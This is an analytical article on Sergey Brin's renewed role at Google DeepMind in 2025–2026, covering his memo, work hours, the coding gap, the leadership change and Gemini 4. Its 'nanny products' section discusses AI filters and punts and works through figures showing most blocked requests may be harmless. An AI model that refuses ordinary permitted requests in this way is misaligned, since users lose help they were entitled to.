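In response, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that talent moved regularly between technology companies and that Google remained focused on attracting people who shared DeepMind's mission. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) gives some support to the first claim. It describes departures across the major AI laboratories in the week that Shazeer and Jumper left, though, as its title suggests, Google fared worst. It is also unusual for a company to lose a technical leader of its main AI model and a Nobel laureate within a few days of each other.

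Google could still attract senior people. In August it hired Barret Zoph, a former head of post-training at OpenAI, as a vice president of research for Gemini, according to Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026). Like Shazeer, Zoph was returning to Google, where he had been a research scientist from 2016 to 2022. It is not known whether Brin was involved in hiring him.

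## Pressure on staff and the 2026 change of leadership

In late February 2025, Brin sent a memo to hundreds of people working on Gemini, asking them to work longer hours and move faster. The New York Times first reported the memo, and a Verge newsletter printed the full text a day later in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Brin wrote that Google had "all the ingredients to win this race" to AGI but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

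### The February 2025 memo

Brin told staff that, in his experience, about 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". He also recommended being in the office at least every weekday, while Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Google's policy required three days. He wrote that people who worked much longer than 60 hours could burn out or lose creativity, and that the few who did the bare minimum were "highly demoralizing to everyone else".

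Brin held no post that let him change the attendance rule, so these were only recommendations, though they came from a controlling shareholder. Some employees pointed out to The Verge's writer that Brin was asking for 12-hour days after having himself retired in 2019, just before the AI boom.

Most of the memo was about how to build models. "Code matters most," Brin wrote, because he expected AGI to arrive when AI began improving itself, at first with a lot of human help. He wanted Gemini to work well on Google's own code and staff to use it for their work. He asked for simple methods, such as not training a separate model when a well-written prompt would do. He also wanted researchers to test many ideas in small experiments before scaling up. He warned that working only at large scale led to minor tweaks and "checkpoint sniping", which seems to mean picking the checkpoint that scores best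 on a test, even though its lead is partly luck.

He also complained about waiting 20 minutes to run a little Python code on Borg, the system that schedules jobs in Google's data centres. Someone running experiments would notice such a delay, so the complaint fits his claim that he had been running small ones himself.

### What "nanny products" meant

In the memo's last point, Brin wrote that Google "can't keep building nanny products". He said its products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that Google needed to trust its users. A filter is typically a separate program that blocks requests or answers that look harmful. A punt is an answer that avoids the request, such as a suggestion to try a search engine instead.

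Filters make two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. If 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 2% of the harmless ones stops 950 harmful requests and nearly 20,000 harmless ones. About 95% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless. If the company loosens the filter so that it blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and 80% of harmful ones, wrongful refusals fall by three-quarters, to about 5,000, but the harmful requests that get through rise from 50 to 200.

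So Brin could be right that users were meeting far too many refusals even if the filters were doing their job. Whether loosening them would be reckless depends on what they block. An extra 150 rude jokes would hardly matter, but an extra 150 answers about making a biological weapon could. In the memo, Brin neither called for removing protections against serious harm nor exempted them. The Verge described him as "seemingly" pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails, which is a possible but broad reading. His complaint is also compatible with asking for a better filter, which could reduce both kinds of error. It is unclear which filters Google changed as a result, if any.

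### Testing the 60-hour week

Brin's only stated evidence for a 60-hour week was his own experience. The economist John Pencavel measured the effect of long hours in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), using First World War records of the weekly hours and output of British munitions workers. Their output was easy to count because they did jobs such as shaping parts for fuses. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

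By that measure, 60 hours is well past the point where output per hour begins to fall, but may be close to the point where total weekly output stops rising. Brin did not say whether by "productivity" he meant output per hour or total output. If he meant total output, 60 hours is a reasonable figure for munitions workers, though most of the benefit would have come by 56 hours.

The comparison with AI research is loose. Factory managers set hours according to the demand for shells, not at random, so busy weeks may have differed in other ways. A researcher's ideas can't be counted the way fuse parts can. Tiredness might also harm research more than factory work, because one bad decision can waste weeks of computing power, or less, because researchers can switch between tasks and often enjoy them. Pencavel's data are better evidence that extra hours bring diminishing returns than that output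 stops rising at any particular number of hours.

By 2026 at least one Google DeepMind engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. Speaking anonymously to Nolan, the engineer attributed the hours to having "so much to do". The engineer said people pushed themselves because they felt they had to catch up, but that telling them to work such weeks constantly "usually doesn't work that well", and they burn out. The current and former employees Nolan interviewed described burnout as a problem too deep for bonuses to offset. Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly expressed excitement about their work.

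The engineer did not name Brin, and the workload would have been heavy without his memo. Staff had other grievances. Google signed a deal in April 2026 that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and more than 580 employees signed a letter against it. A group in London began a union campaign the next month.

### The coding gap

Gemini 3 briefly took the lead in late 2025, prompting OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Gemini 3, and Google lagged badly in coding, the ability Brin had put first in his memo.

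The engineer Nolan cited dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Two people gave Cai (2026) a related explanation in the Reuters article *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. They said limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left areas such as coding short of resources.

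If they are right, Brin had identified the correct priority months before Google neglected it. That suggests his judgment was good, but that his word was not enough to direct the company. He may not have pressed the point after the memo, or he may have pressed it and lost to people who had search and chat products to defend.

Brin increased the pressure in April 2026, just after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. He told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources. Relying on a single source is less of a weakness here than it would be for a private conversation, because a speech to hundreds of people is hard to invent. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his recent involvement.

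In another memo to AI staff, quoted in VibecodedThis's *Google Formed a Strike Team to Catch Claude Code*, Brin wrote that Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". Agentic models carry out long tasks with little supervision, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Brin wanted Google's models to become the "primary developers" of finished code, with engineers presumably doing more directing and checking.

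The same month, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models. According to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, which summarises that report, one source said that Brin and Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, had both been directly involved. The blog's headline goes further, describing Brin as "running" the team.

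Part of the plan was to train models on Google's internal code. A model trained only on public code makes mistakes that a new employee would make, because its training data does not include the private tools and libraries that Google's engineers use every day. Training on internal code would help with ordinary work, and it also served Brin's larger aim, since a model that can do the work of Google's engineers can help build its successor. One of Cai's sources said that Brin was pushing resources towards this kind of self-improvement. Meanwhile, according to VibecodedThis, some of Google's engineers were using Anthropic's Claude Code instead of Gemini.

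In August, Google was also in talks to buy Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up of about 35 people that trains AI agents to write software, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). The price under discussion was more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee.

None of this came in time to keep Gemini 3.5 Pro on schedule. Google unveiled the model in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines. Cai's sources said that Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because it still trailed rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding. Some company sources also blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. In August a Google spokesperson said that the model was in testing and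 acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agentic work.

### The reorganisation of 5 August

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and a Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions for the lab. Dean and Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop with two colleagues, and Google planned to invest in the company.

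The handover was less abrupt for Gemini than it looked. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year. Two said Hassabis had passed management of Gemini to deputies shortly after starting it in 2023. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View in 2025 and had Brin's backing, according to one source.

The Financial Times saw the change as a transfer of power to California that strengthened Brin's position. Its article was based on accounts from 12 people familiar with Google, including current and former employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. By then Kavukcuoglu was leading Gemini from a desk next to Brin's. Several people said senior executives had been frustrated with Hassabis for paying too little attention to commercial needs. One source of frustration was his decision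 to make AlphaFold free.

In another summary of the same article, 鲍's *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, a person close to Google disputed the talk of tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the original launch of Gemini. *谷歌AI重组* (2026), by 机器之心, reports that a friend said Hassabis was relieved and excited because he could keep considerable influence without moving to the United States and spend more time on Isomorphic. A friend has reason to present a demotion kindly, but Hassabis had apparently been withdrawing from Gemini's management for years, so the relief may have been real.

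Google published the announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, under the names of Pichai and Hassabis (2026). The passages Axios quotes from the memos by Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu do not mention Brin. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and Hassabis said he wanted time and space for the big picture. On paper, Kavukcuoglu now answered to Pichai for Gemini, and Brin held no position between or above them except his seat on Alphabet's board.

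A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in its research. Even if all of this is true, it does not answer the employees' main point, because a lab can keep many senior people in London while the person who makes the final decisions works in California. At a meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several non-technical teams were moving out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure.

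The Financial Times was probably right about the direction of the change, but no one has identified any new powers that Brin gained. Formal control went to a man he already supported and sat beside. That would make it easier for Brin to get his way when the two agree, but it is unclear what happens when they disagree.

### A founder in the micro-kitchen

The September 2026 reports that Brin was working from an office kitchen all seem to come from one Business Insider article. Fischer, retelling it in Portuguese, called the converted snack area a sort of improvised command centre and added that teams working on Gemini's coding abilities had moved nearby. Quiroz-Gutierrez drew on the same article for the claim that Brin's influence had grown partly because he could cut through bureaucracy and secure resources.

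These retellings do not confirm one another. However, the Financial Times had independently reported a month earlier that Brin and Kavukcuoglu sat side by side, and Business Insider's eight sources are enough to establish the seating arrangement. How much Brin decided is harder to establish, because few of his colleagues would have seen a decision from start to finish.

Some employees were glad to have Brin there. "You will see Sergey being incredibly hands-on," one DeepMind engineer told Nolan, but the engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen" and not a very inspiring leader. Google replied that Hassabis was "present", covered both the London and Mountain View time zones, was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

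The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hassabis, who was running a drug company as well as a laboratory with many projects on two continents, while Brin could choose one project and sit with the people working on it. Still, the engineer was describing something directly observable, and Hassabis had publicly praised Brin's programming. The praise shows that some staff found Brin's presence encouraging, but it doesn't show that he made good decisions. It also comes from very few people, and the same engineer complained about 60-hour weeks.

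### Gemini 4 and the question of credit

Google's results improved in the autumn, when it released several versions of Gemini 4. The most capable, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored highly with some independent evaluators, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Brin may have helped by pushing resources towards the work he favoured. But Cai reported that Pichai had told Wall Street analysts in July that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage of chips. Kavukcuoglu also had authority over the models. The August reorganisation can explain only part of the improvement, because Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4 by then. Brin's push in April came early enough that it could have mattered more than the reorganisation.

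Brin's influence is easiest to see in coding. He called it the top priority in February 2025, worked with the strike team in 2026, and had coding teams near his desk by September. But Google would probably have made coding a priority without him once Anthropic was so far ahead. He also had the same access and influence during the summer when Google neglected coding.
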